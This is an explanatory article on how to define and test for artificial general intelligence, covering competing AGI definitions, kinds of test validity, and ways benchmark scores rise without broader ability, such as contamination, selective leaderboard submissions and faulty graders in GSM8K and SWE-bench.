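# Testing for artificial general intelligence: why benchmark scores and real-world performance diverge, and how to measure general capability

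## Choosing a definition of AGI and stating what the test must show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine with human-level ability across a broad range of tasks. Narrow AI, such as a chess engine or a spelling checker, does only one kind of task. Several companies name AGI as their goal, and governments and safety researchers want to know how near it is. Testing for AGI is difficult, partly because researchers define it in conflicting ways, so a system can pass a test built for one definition and fail one built for another. Test scores also diverge from performance at ordinary work, because a test samples a small and tidy part of what people do.

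*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) traces the first use of the term "artificial general intelligence" to Mark Gubrud in 1997. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used wherever an operation would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, independently proposed the phrase in 2001 as the title for a book by Ben Goertzel, which Goertzel and Pennachin published in 2007. The book instead emphasized a degree of self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that were not part of the system's knowledge when it was built. The early literature thus included both usefulness in human work and the ability to learn, and later definitions still differ in how much weight they give each.

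The disagreement reached the news in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When they asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and noted that no contract depended on it any longer (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) collected reactions. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that AGI had arrived. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said that no definition or measurement was stable enough to settle the matter. Others think AGI arrived years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it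 to the arrival of large language models, because people can ask such a model for an open-ended range of things (Musser, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). Much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed on what Astra can do.

### Parts of a test and kinds of validity

Most tests of AI systems are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A test that bears on AGI usually also needs a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same tasks under stated conditions. Once a score is reported, somebody makes a claim about what it shows. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. An answer is scored as correct only if it exactly matches the stored one, and the benchmark's makers present the score as evidence about multi-step mathematical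 reasoning. Such reasoning is what psychologists call a construct, a quality that nobody can observe directly and that a test can measure only through its effects.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. In a driving test, the construct is the ability to drive safely, and the examiner has perhaps forty minutes on a weekday morning to sample it.

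Content validity depends on whether the tasks cover the important parts of the construct. A driving test held only on quiet streets in daylight leaves out motorways, rain and darkness, however carefully it is marked. Predictive validity is how well the score predicts performance outside the test. A licensing authority could check it by following new drivers for two years to see whether those who passed with few faults crash less often than those who barely passed. Convergent validity means agreement with other measures of the same construct, such as the opinion of an instructor who has taught the candidate for thirty lessons. Discriminant validity means that the score does not simply track something else. The driving test would lack it if candidates did better mainly because they knew the streets around the test centre or understood the examiner's accent more easily.

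A test can agree with similar tests and still predict real-world outcomes poorly. Scores on a written road-sign test, for example, may closely match scores on other road-sign tests but predict very few accidents. Testing for AGI is harder because there is no equivalent of an accident record until people agree on what a generally capable system should be able to do. The definition of AGI settles this, and so determines which tasks the test must cover and which later events would count as evidence for or against the score.

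### Reward across all computable environments

The most abstract definition in wide use comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They gathered informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, took out what these had in common, and arrived at an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Then they turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation together with a reward, a number from 0 to 1, the agent answers with an action, and the exchange continues. The agent's universal intelligence is

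Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

- π (pi) is the agent, meaning any rule that turns the history so far into a next action.
- μ (mu) is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward. A game of chess against a given opponent is an environment, and so is guessing coin tosses.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, on the condition that the total reward never exceeds 1.
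- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the reference machine.
- Υ (upsilon) is the resulting score.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight given to each environment. Each additional bit of description halves the weight, so an environment with a ten-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a twenty-bit description about one in a million. This weighting follows Occam's razor, the rule that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence should be preferred. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests for people also reward choosing the simplest explanation. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

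Their example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, shows how the formula scores a specialist. Deep Blue gets a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight, and it gets little reward in nearly all the others, so its total is very low. A crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations would score higher, because almost every environment has some regularity it can exploit.

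Nobody can compute Υ. Proving that a program is the shortest one for a job requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever, with no general method for telling which. The sum also has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter presented their formula as a definition, separate from any practical test. They thought it better to define the concept as cleanly as possible and accept that tests only approximate it, and test designers can still use their argument. Suppose mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of statistical checks. Someone could then construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passes every check, and it would be random by definition. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating Υ by generating environments at random and weighting the agent's results by program length. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*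 (Legg and Veness, 2011) attempted such an approximation, and it also described the original as a theoretical definition unsuited to evaluating real agents directly.

The choice of reference machine is a more serious problem. Program length depends on the programming language, so changing the machine changes the weights. This matters less for measuring complexity alone, because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that the effect on agents' scores can be large, although Legg and Hutter had expected it to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. The proof takes any computable behaviour, such as doing nothing, and constructs an environment that acts normally while the agent keeps to that behaviour but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. A suitable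 reference machine gives this environment a very short program and therefore a dominant weight, so doing nothing scores close to the maximum on that machine. The same technique lowers the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent that scores highest on its own reference machine, to nearly the minimum on another.

Leike and Hutter regard such machines as unnatural, but they found no accepted criterion for a natural one. Requiring the chosen machine to be easy to simulate on a standard machine leaves open which standard to choose. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that, on any machine, performance in environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits almost completely determines the score, even though almost all environments are more complex. Test designers who use this measure still have to decide how much each task should count.

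### Definitions that compare the system with people

Most other definitions take human beings as the yardstick, and they differ over which people, which tasks and how many of the tasks. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, use two axes. Performance is how well a system does a task in comparison with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. The performance axis has these steps:

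| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General systems at this level in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | work that people do through an online marketplace |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
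| 3, Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold | none |

Above Level 1, a system is compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Its English writing, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English, which is a harder standard than comparison with the general population. To count as Competent AGI, a system must reach the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, and it may do much better on some.

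Morris and colleagues also say that a system can qualify as AGI regardless of how it works inside or whether anyone has put it to use. Having a body makes a system more general but is not necessary for AGI. They do require metacognitive abilities, including knowing when to ask for help and learning new skills, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for every possible use. The ability to learn new skills is also central to François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning.

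The proposal is not yet a test, because it doesn't specify which tasks make up the general range, what share of them a system must master, or whether failing some tasks should disqualify it outright. The paper suggests that the required share will be very high but probably below 100%, since people's abilities are also uneven and we call people generally intelligent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel fault the scheme's generality axis for sorting systems into "narrow" and "general" with nothing in between, and that they propose five degrees of generality. Their objection is a strong one for anyone grading current systems, because most of these systems do many things well but still fall short on the majority of tasks.

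OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Statistical offices already collect data on paid work, which makes the definition easier to apply, but several choices remain before it can be tested. "Most" could refer to the number of occupations, hours worked or wages paid. "Outperform humans" could mean the typical worker or the best one. The definition also doesn't say whether physical work counts, although much paid work is physical. Morris and colleagues inferred that OpenAI did not have physical work in mind, because it had closed its robotics division in 2021. They matched the Charter's threshold to their Level 4, two steps above the Competent level that fits most other definitions. Two people may therefore both report that a system has reached AGI when one means the level of the median skilled adult and the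 other means the top 1%. OpenAI has not made the wording more precise since. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, repeats the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but does not define AGI.

Psychologists have measured general ability in people for more than a century, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes that the AI debate has mostly gone on without them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of mental abilities. It breaks those abilities down using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model behind most clinical intelligence tests since the late 1990s. Psychologists arrived at the theory through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of test scores that rise and fall together and inferring a common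 ability behind each group. The theory arranges abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing beneath it, and narrow abilities such as scanning a crowded picture at the bottom.

From the broad abilities the paper derives ten domains worth ten points each, and a total of 100% signifies AGI. The scores it gave to two OpenAI models are now of historical interest:

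| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from decoding words to composition | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | new problems, planning, inferring other minds | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in attention | 2 | 4 |
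| Long-term memory storage | retaining new facts, stories and procedures | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | fluent recall without invention | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | perceiving, reasoning about and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

It would be hard to find a healthy adult who scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The paper calls such profiles "jagged". A single total hides this unevenness, and adding up ten equally weighted domains is itself a contestable choice.

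Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly limit their claim to "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". They leave out motor skills and touch, and do not offer the score as a forecast of automation. The paper specifies abilities with sample questions rather than a fixed dataset, and anyone may assess a system by hand with the best evaluations available at the time. The definition can therefore outlast any one set of questions, but two assessors using different questions may reach different totals.

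A theory about people may not apply to machines, because factor analysis shows which abilities go together in human beings, and those abilities may not go together in a language model. Morris and colleagues had warned that tests from human psychology may lack construct validity for computers and need checking first. The evidence also leaves room for different choices of domain. Burnell and colleagues too started from research on human cognition and ended with ten headings, but theirs include attention, metacognition, executive functions and social cognition, and they measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware. They also use a different human standard, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who would be easier to beat at most specialised tasks than the skilled adults in the Levels scheme.

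### One imagined system under four definitions

Suppose a company builds a system for office work that drafts contracts, reconciles accounts, writes software and answers customers better than 95% of experienced office workers. The system has no body, and it retains nothing from one session to the next, so a correction made on Monday has no effect on Tuesday.

Under the Charter, the answer depends on how the tester measures work. If office work made up 40% of all hours worked and 60% of all wages (figures chosen only for illustration), the system would outperform people at most economically valuable work by wages but not by hours. If the tester restricts "work" to what people do at a computer, the system passes easily. Its poor memory matters only where it makes the work worse. Some office jobs consist largely of knowing what happened last month, so assuming that the system excels at them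 means assuming it has some substitute for memory, such as notes it reads at the start of each session. Memory also affects whether the system is "highly autonomous", since a system that needs a person to brief it every morning is hardly working alone.

The system fares less well under the Levels scheme. Its lack of a body does not count against it, and it performs its tasks at the Expert level, above the 90th percentile. But the scheme defines generality as a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills, and office work is only part of that range. As described, the system is Expert Narrow AI. If it can pick up an unfamiliar procedure within a session and apply it until the session ends, a tester could argue that it does learn, because Morris and colleagues do not state how long a skill must last.

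Hendrycks and colleagues treat retaining new information as a separate domain. A system that stores nothing scores zero there, so it can reach at most 90% overall and does not meet their definition. Skill at office tasks does not guarantee full marks in the other domains, because the ten domains also cover rhythm, image perception and reaction time. Lacking a body again does not affect the result.

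Universal intelligence ranks agents on a scale but sets no threshold for general intelligence. It does imply that forgetting lowers an agent's score, and Legg and Hutter give a small example of why. In one of their environments, the agent earns a reward whenever its action differs from its previous action, so the best policy is to alternate between up and down. An agent that cannot connect its present action with the one before cannot discover this, however good it is at everything else. Many environments reward memory over longer stretches. A version of the office system that retained what it learned would therefore generally score higher than the one that forgets, but nobody can calculate by how much.

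So the same machine is AGI by one reading of the Charter, narrow by the Levels scheme and at best 90% of the way to AGI by the psychological definition, even when everyone agrees on how it behaves. Someone forecasting effects on employment has good reason to start with the Charter, since a test that deducts points for a poor sense of rhythm would mislead them. If the concern is systems that acquire abilities after release, the definition should require learning.

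### How often existing benchmarks define what they measure

Benchmark designers often skip this step. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers, published between 2018 and 2024 at leading machine learning and language processing conferences, for those that introduced a language model benchmark. A keyword search narrowed the set to 2,189 papers, and screening by a language model narrowed it to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 of those and answered a list of questions about each paper's construct, tasks, scoring and claims.

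Of the 445 benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions contested, meaning that the term, such as "harmlessness", has many possible definitions or no clear one. Roughly 260 of the benchmarks, or nearly 60%, therefore measured something that their makers had either not defined or defined in a way that other specialists might reject. Evidence of construct validity appeared in 53.4% of the papers.

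The second figure is probably generous. The reviewers counted a paper as giving evidence even if, for example, its authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better, which is much weaker evidence than a two-year follow-up of new drivers. Only 32.4% of the papers compared models with a human baseline, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are approximate because the coding involved judgement, and reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also includes no papers after 2024, so it misses the newer benchmarks that use paid work. The scores can still be accurate, but for many benchmarks a reader knows which model scored higher and has no stated reason to think that the difference extends to anything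 else.

A test with a sound definition can still measure the wrong thing if its tasks aren't checked. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. AIME forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. These questions were a reasonable sample of the skill for people. But language models have particular trouble with large numbers, so a high score would not predict how well they handle the figures an engineer might use. Content validity depends on who is taking the test, and a designer who borrows tasks from human exams has to establish it again for AI systems.

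### The form of a testable claim

The claim "this model is AGI" is too vague for a test to support or refute. In Information Age, Johnson responded to the Astra launch by questioning the phrase "generally smarter than humans", asking which humans, smarter at what, in which environments, and with what tools or memory. Such a claim becomes testable once the person making it answers these questions before the test, by naming the system, the tasks, the standard and the conditions.

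The system being tested is usually a model plus a scaffold, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. The same model can do far better with one scaffold than with another. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and because a model without those parts does not resemble what people use. They concede that the score then partly reflects the scaffold, just as a calculator helps a person do arithmetic without making them cleverer. The claim should therefore name the version and tools tested, and should not be extended to another scaffold without a new test.

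The tester must specify the full range of tasks the claim covers, the tasks in the test, and how the test tasks were selected from that range. Fifty accounting problems that happened to be available support a claim about only those fifty problems. A random sample of an accountancy firm's assignments from one year supports a claim about that firm's work, and a claim about cognitive tasks in general would need a far wider sample.

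The standard has three parts: a group of people, a position within that group, and the share of tasks on which the system must reach that position. "Human level" could refer to secondary-school graduates, skilled adults or the best specialist alive, and these often differ more in ability than two generations of models do. The tester needs to set the share as a number before the results come in, since otherwise they can choose one that suits them.

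People and systems must be tested under the same conditions. Burnell and colleagues ask that both receive the same instructions, response format and access to tools. The statement should also specify time limits, the number of attempts and any human help. Because a model can give quite different results when it repeats a task, one good run is weak evidence, and the claim should include the number of runs and the uncertainty of the estimate.

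A claim that meets these requirements might read: "Version 3 of the office system, using its standard browser and spreadsheet tools, completes at least 90% of 400 tasks at least as well as the median accountant with five years' experience. The tasks are drawn at random from last year's assignments at twenty accountancy firms. The accountant has the same files, software and hours as the system, and each makes one attempt without help." This wording makes clear what result would refute the claim and that the claim covers only accountancy.

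To conclude that a system is an AGI, testers need many such claims and a definition that sets how many are enough. Morris and colleagues observe that a tester can show a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot do adequately. Showing that it is one is harder, because the system has to pass most of a broad suite, including new tasks that the testers add after the developers have seen the old ones.

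## How a benchmark score can rise without broader ability, and how to detect it

An AI system can do well on a benchmark without being much better at anything else, just as a learner driver can do well on a driving test by knowing the streets around the test centre. Developers know most benchmarks in advance and have a strong incentive to prepare for them, because a high score brings customers, investment and press coverage.

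The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. It is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A benchmark score tracks ability well enough until developers work on raising it directly. They then tend to find the easiest ways to raise it, some of which add little ability. Other gains do reflect broader ability. If a developer raises a mathematics score by improving the model's reasoning, the gain carries over to other mathematics, and perhaps further. A tester therefore has to estimate how much of a gain also appears on tasks that the developer could not aim at.

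### Contamination and training on similar tasks

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because language models learn from text collected across the web, which includes the questions of most public benchmarks, often with solutions and discussion. A model that has seen an answer may recall it instead of working it out. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) describes how Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems posted before 5 September 2021 but none of those posted later. Memorization is the most likely explanation, since the site's easy problems did not suddenly become much harder.

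Developers can remove every test question from the training data and still train on thousands that closely resemble them. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a suspicion that this happens with SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of training on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors type a prompt and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The researchers trained versions of a model on the same total amount of data but varied the share that came from the Arena. On ArenaHard, a test set of Arena-style prompts, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with no Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. The Arena data had limited benefit on other tasks. Someone who uses a chatbot much as Arena visitors do would notice an improvement, but the higher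 win rate doesn't show that the model's general quality doubled.

### Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at problems. It is easiest to run at scale when a program can check the result, as with a numerical answer or a piece of code. Such problems also make convenient benchmarks. *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?*, an essay from early 2025, argues that AI systems quickly approach 100% on benchmarks because success that is easy to measure is also easy to train on.

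The gains can be real for problems with checkable answers. They are weaker evidence about work without an answer key, such as the essay's example of planning a child's summer around camp dates, other families' holidays and the child's own interests. A benchmark made up only of checkable problems leaves out much of ordinary work, so it cannot show whether the improvement extends to it.

### Publishing the best of many submissions

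Every score depends partly on luck, so a developer who submits several versions and publishes only the best result tends to publish a lucky one. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let some companies do this. Between January and March 2025, they counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterward. They found none from academic laboratories.

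To test the effect of chance, researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the leaderboard's organisers. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points in each direction, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap, but a company could have published the higher score and withdrawn the lower. If those margins are the usual 95% intervals, the highest score among 27 identical copies would on average be about 20 points above their true level.

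Real variants differ, which increases the possible advantage. Two versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The advantage from a large number of variants is less certain because the paper reports conflicting simulation results, with a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard.

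Developers normally choose among candidate models, but the score misleads when they report the same measurement they used to choose. Retesting the chosen model on different questions would remove most of the luck from its score. Branford and Kraft also cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, called the Llama 4 results "fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, so the scores did not all come from one model.

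### Shortcuts in the questions or the grader

A model can also get the right answer without using the skill being tested. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes models that had to decide whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes the whole formula true. Some could reach deceptively high accuracy by answering "satisfiable" too often. If 70% of the formulas in a test were satisfiable, a program that always gave that answer would score 70% without reading any of them. The researchers therefore required a model that answered "satisfiable" to supply values that made the formula true, which a program could check.

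Graders can also pass work that doesn't do what the task asked. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, another benchmark of software work. One task asked for a change that would let people register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests supplied an email address, so neither checked whether people could register without one. Lenient tests were the most common fault in the audit. A higher score on such tasks may mean only that a system has become better at writing code that passes weak tests. Even sound tests leave out some of what a project's maintainers check before accepting a change.

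### GSM1k: a freshly written copy of a public test

The clearest way to measure these effects is to write a new version of the test. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) presents GSM1k, a new version of the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K made at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations. Human writers saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded the problem if the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check and 1,375 passed a further review. The team then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

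A model could score lower on GSM1k simply because the new problems were harder, so the researchers checked the match in several ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k and paid them for spotting the odd one out. The participants succeeded 21.83% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, which suggests that the new set was slightly easier if anything.
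- GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, two models too old to have seen GSM8K, did about equally well on both. This check is weak, because such early models solve few problems on either set.

The largest drops in accuracy from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 percentage points. (A summary by Scale Labs reports drops of up to 13 points, but the revised paper no longer uses that figure.) The Phi and Mistral families scored lower on GSM1k at almost every model size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Even the models with large drops could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still answered more than half of GSM1k correctly.

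Contamination explained only part of this. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of the GSM8K test questions, assuming that models assign higher probabilities to text they have seen before. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.36. One Mistral model trained by reinforcement learning had a large gap but did not assign the text an especially high probability. The researchers suspected that its reward system had leaked information about the solutions. The Llemma models had almost no gap, even though their training data included a few GSM8K examples. Searching for leaked questions is therefore not enough to show how much they raised a score.

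These results describe models from 2024. The two tests would reveal little about the best current models, because top models already scored above 95% on GSM8K in June 2024, which leaves almost no room for a gap.

### GSM-Symbolic: the same questions with details changed

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) used a cheaper method. It turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with variable names and numbers, and produced 50 versions of each. It also included harder versions with extra clauses, and a set called GSM-NoOp, whose questions contain a remark that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are "a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

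The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 25 models.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally. The drops in score after names and numbers were changed give this only modest support. A score of 87% on 100 questions could easily be six or seven points off by chance, and the researchers concede in an appendix that the drops are not statistically significant under the assumptions their critics prefer. Extra clauses make a problem harder for anyone, so a lower score on problems with added clauses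 does not by itself indicate memorisation. Adding irrelevant remarks produced much larger drops, and this result made the paper famous.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 re-run, casts doubt on how to interpret those drops. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the paper used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new irrelevant remarks, 945 of them usable. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then assessed whether each remark was truly irrelevant or whether a sensible reader might take it into account, and only 117 were judged irrelevant. On those, the scores of Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was the same version that Apple would have tested in 2024, so better models cannot fully explain the smaller drop. Many of the remarks were probably ambiguous, and the models reasonably guessed that the questioner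 had mentioned them for a purpose.

The filter is questionable because GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the remarks and a second model kept 36%, with poor agreement between them. Strict filtering may also have removed difficult questions along with unfair ones. But the drop disappeared with either filter, so the original result is poor evidence against current models.

Other alterations still lower scores. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the presentation of problems from AIME, the American competition, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 8%, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, and some open-weight models fell to zero on certain changes. In an example from *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), experts rewrote an olympiad-style problem without changing its answer, and the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, fell from 70% to 20%. One chosen example doesn't show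 how common such failures are.

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) expanded the 100 GSM-Symbolic questions into 4,473 tests with graded alterations. It tested four models, most of them older. The stronger ones coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and format changes. All four did badly when a question came with contradictory instructions, and all tended to calculate an answer even when a question rested on an impossible premise. These are weaknesses, but a model that obeys a misleading instruction may still understand the arithmetic, so testers have to decide whether each altered question still measures the original skill.

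### Leaked answers and faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks based on real problem reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its change satisfies tests it cannot see. Software engineers chose the 500 tasks from 1,699 candidates to remove unfair ones, and companies then used the benchmark as a standard measure of coding ability for about 18 months.

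In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* announced that the company would stop reporting scores on the benchmark. The decision was based on an audit of 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that required a particular implementation (35.5%) or checked for features the task description never mentioned (18.8%). That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, and the other tasks were sound, a system relying on skill alone would score at most about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%.

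Leaked information can help a model pass tasks with such faults. One task, from the Django project, required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1, and the model used it. Altogether GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, though some of these may have been lucky guesses. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, 31 tasks make up 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

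OpenAI also looked for memorised answers in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and up to 15 turns to try to elicit the memorised answers from the model being tested, while a judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models reproduced the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's identification number. This shows that every model tested had been exposed to some of the tasks, but not what share of each score came from memory.

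OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The next day, the independent audit that found the email loophole was published with a warning against SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. By then the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the faults lowered scores by rejecting good solutions and others raised them by accepting incomplete ones, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct the total.

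### A procedure for detecting gains that do not carry over

No single check catches every way a score can rise without broader ability. For example, testing a model on newly written questions of the same kind reveals memorised answers, but a model trained on thousands of similar questions will do well on the new ones too.

| How the score rose | What reveals it | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | a smaller gain on new questions; recall of exact wording | new questions copied closely from old ones |
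| Training on similar tasks | little gain on tasks of a different form | a fresh set that resembles the public one |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | little gain on work that people must judge | a test with only checkable answers |
| Best of many submissions | a lower score when the chosen version runs again on new questions | attempts that the developer never discloses |
| Shortcuts | a drop when the grader also demands proof or stricter tests | a fresh set with the same flaw |

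The tester should first write new questions to the same specification as the public benchmark, after the training data of the systems under test was collected. Someone other than the writer should then solve every question without seeing the intended answer. Scale AI lost a third of its problems at that stage, so a tester who needs 500 questions should plan to write at least 750.

The tester next confirms that the two sets are equally difficult, which can be done by giving both to people in timed trials and to models that predate the public set. Neither check is enough alone, since questions that people find equally hard may not be equally hard for a model. The tester then runs an older and a newer version of the system on both sets under identical conditions and compares the gains. Comparing gains is safer than comparing single scores because a small constant difference in difficulty roughly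 cancels out.

Next, the tester changes irrelevant details (names, numbers, order and wording) to make several versions of each question, and has people confirm that a careful reader would still give the expected answer. Templates make this easier. Roig's benchmark of office tasks uses 19 templates with 30 random versions of each, and the files and databases can change along with the questions. *GSM-SEM* (2026) generates new variants of school mathematics problems while keeping the final answer fixed, so testers don't have to check a new answer each time. Templates that only swap numbers cover a tiny part of the range of possible problems, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so they complement newly written questions but cannot replace them.

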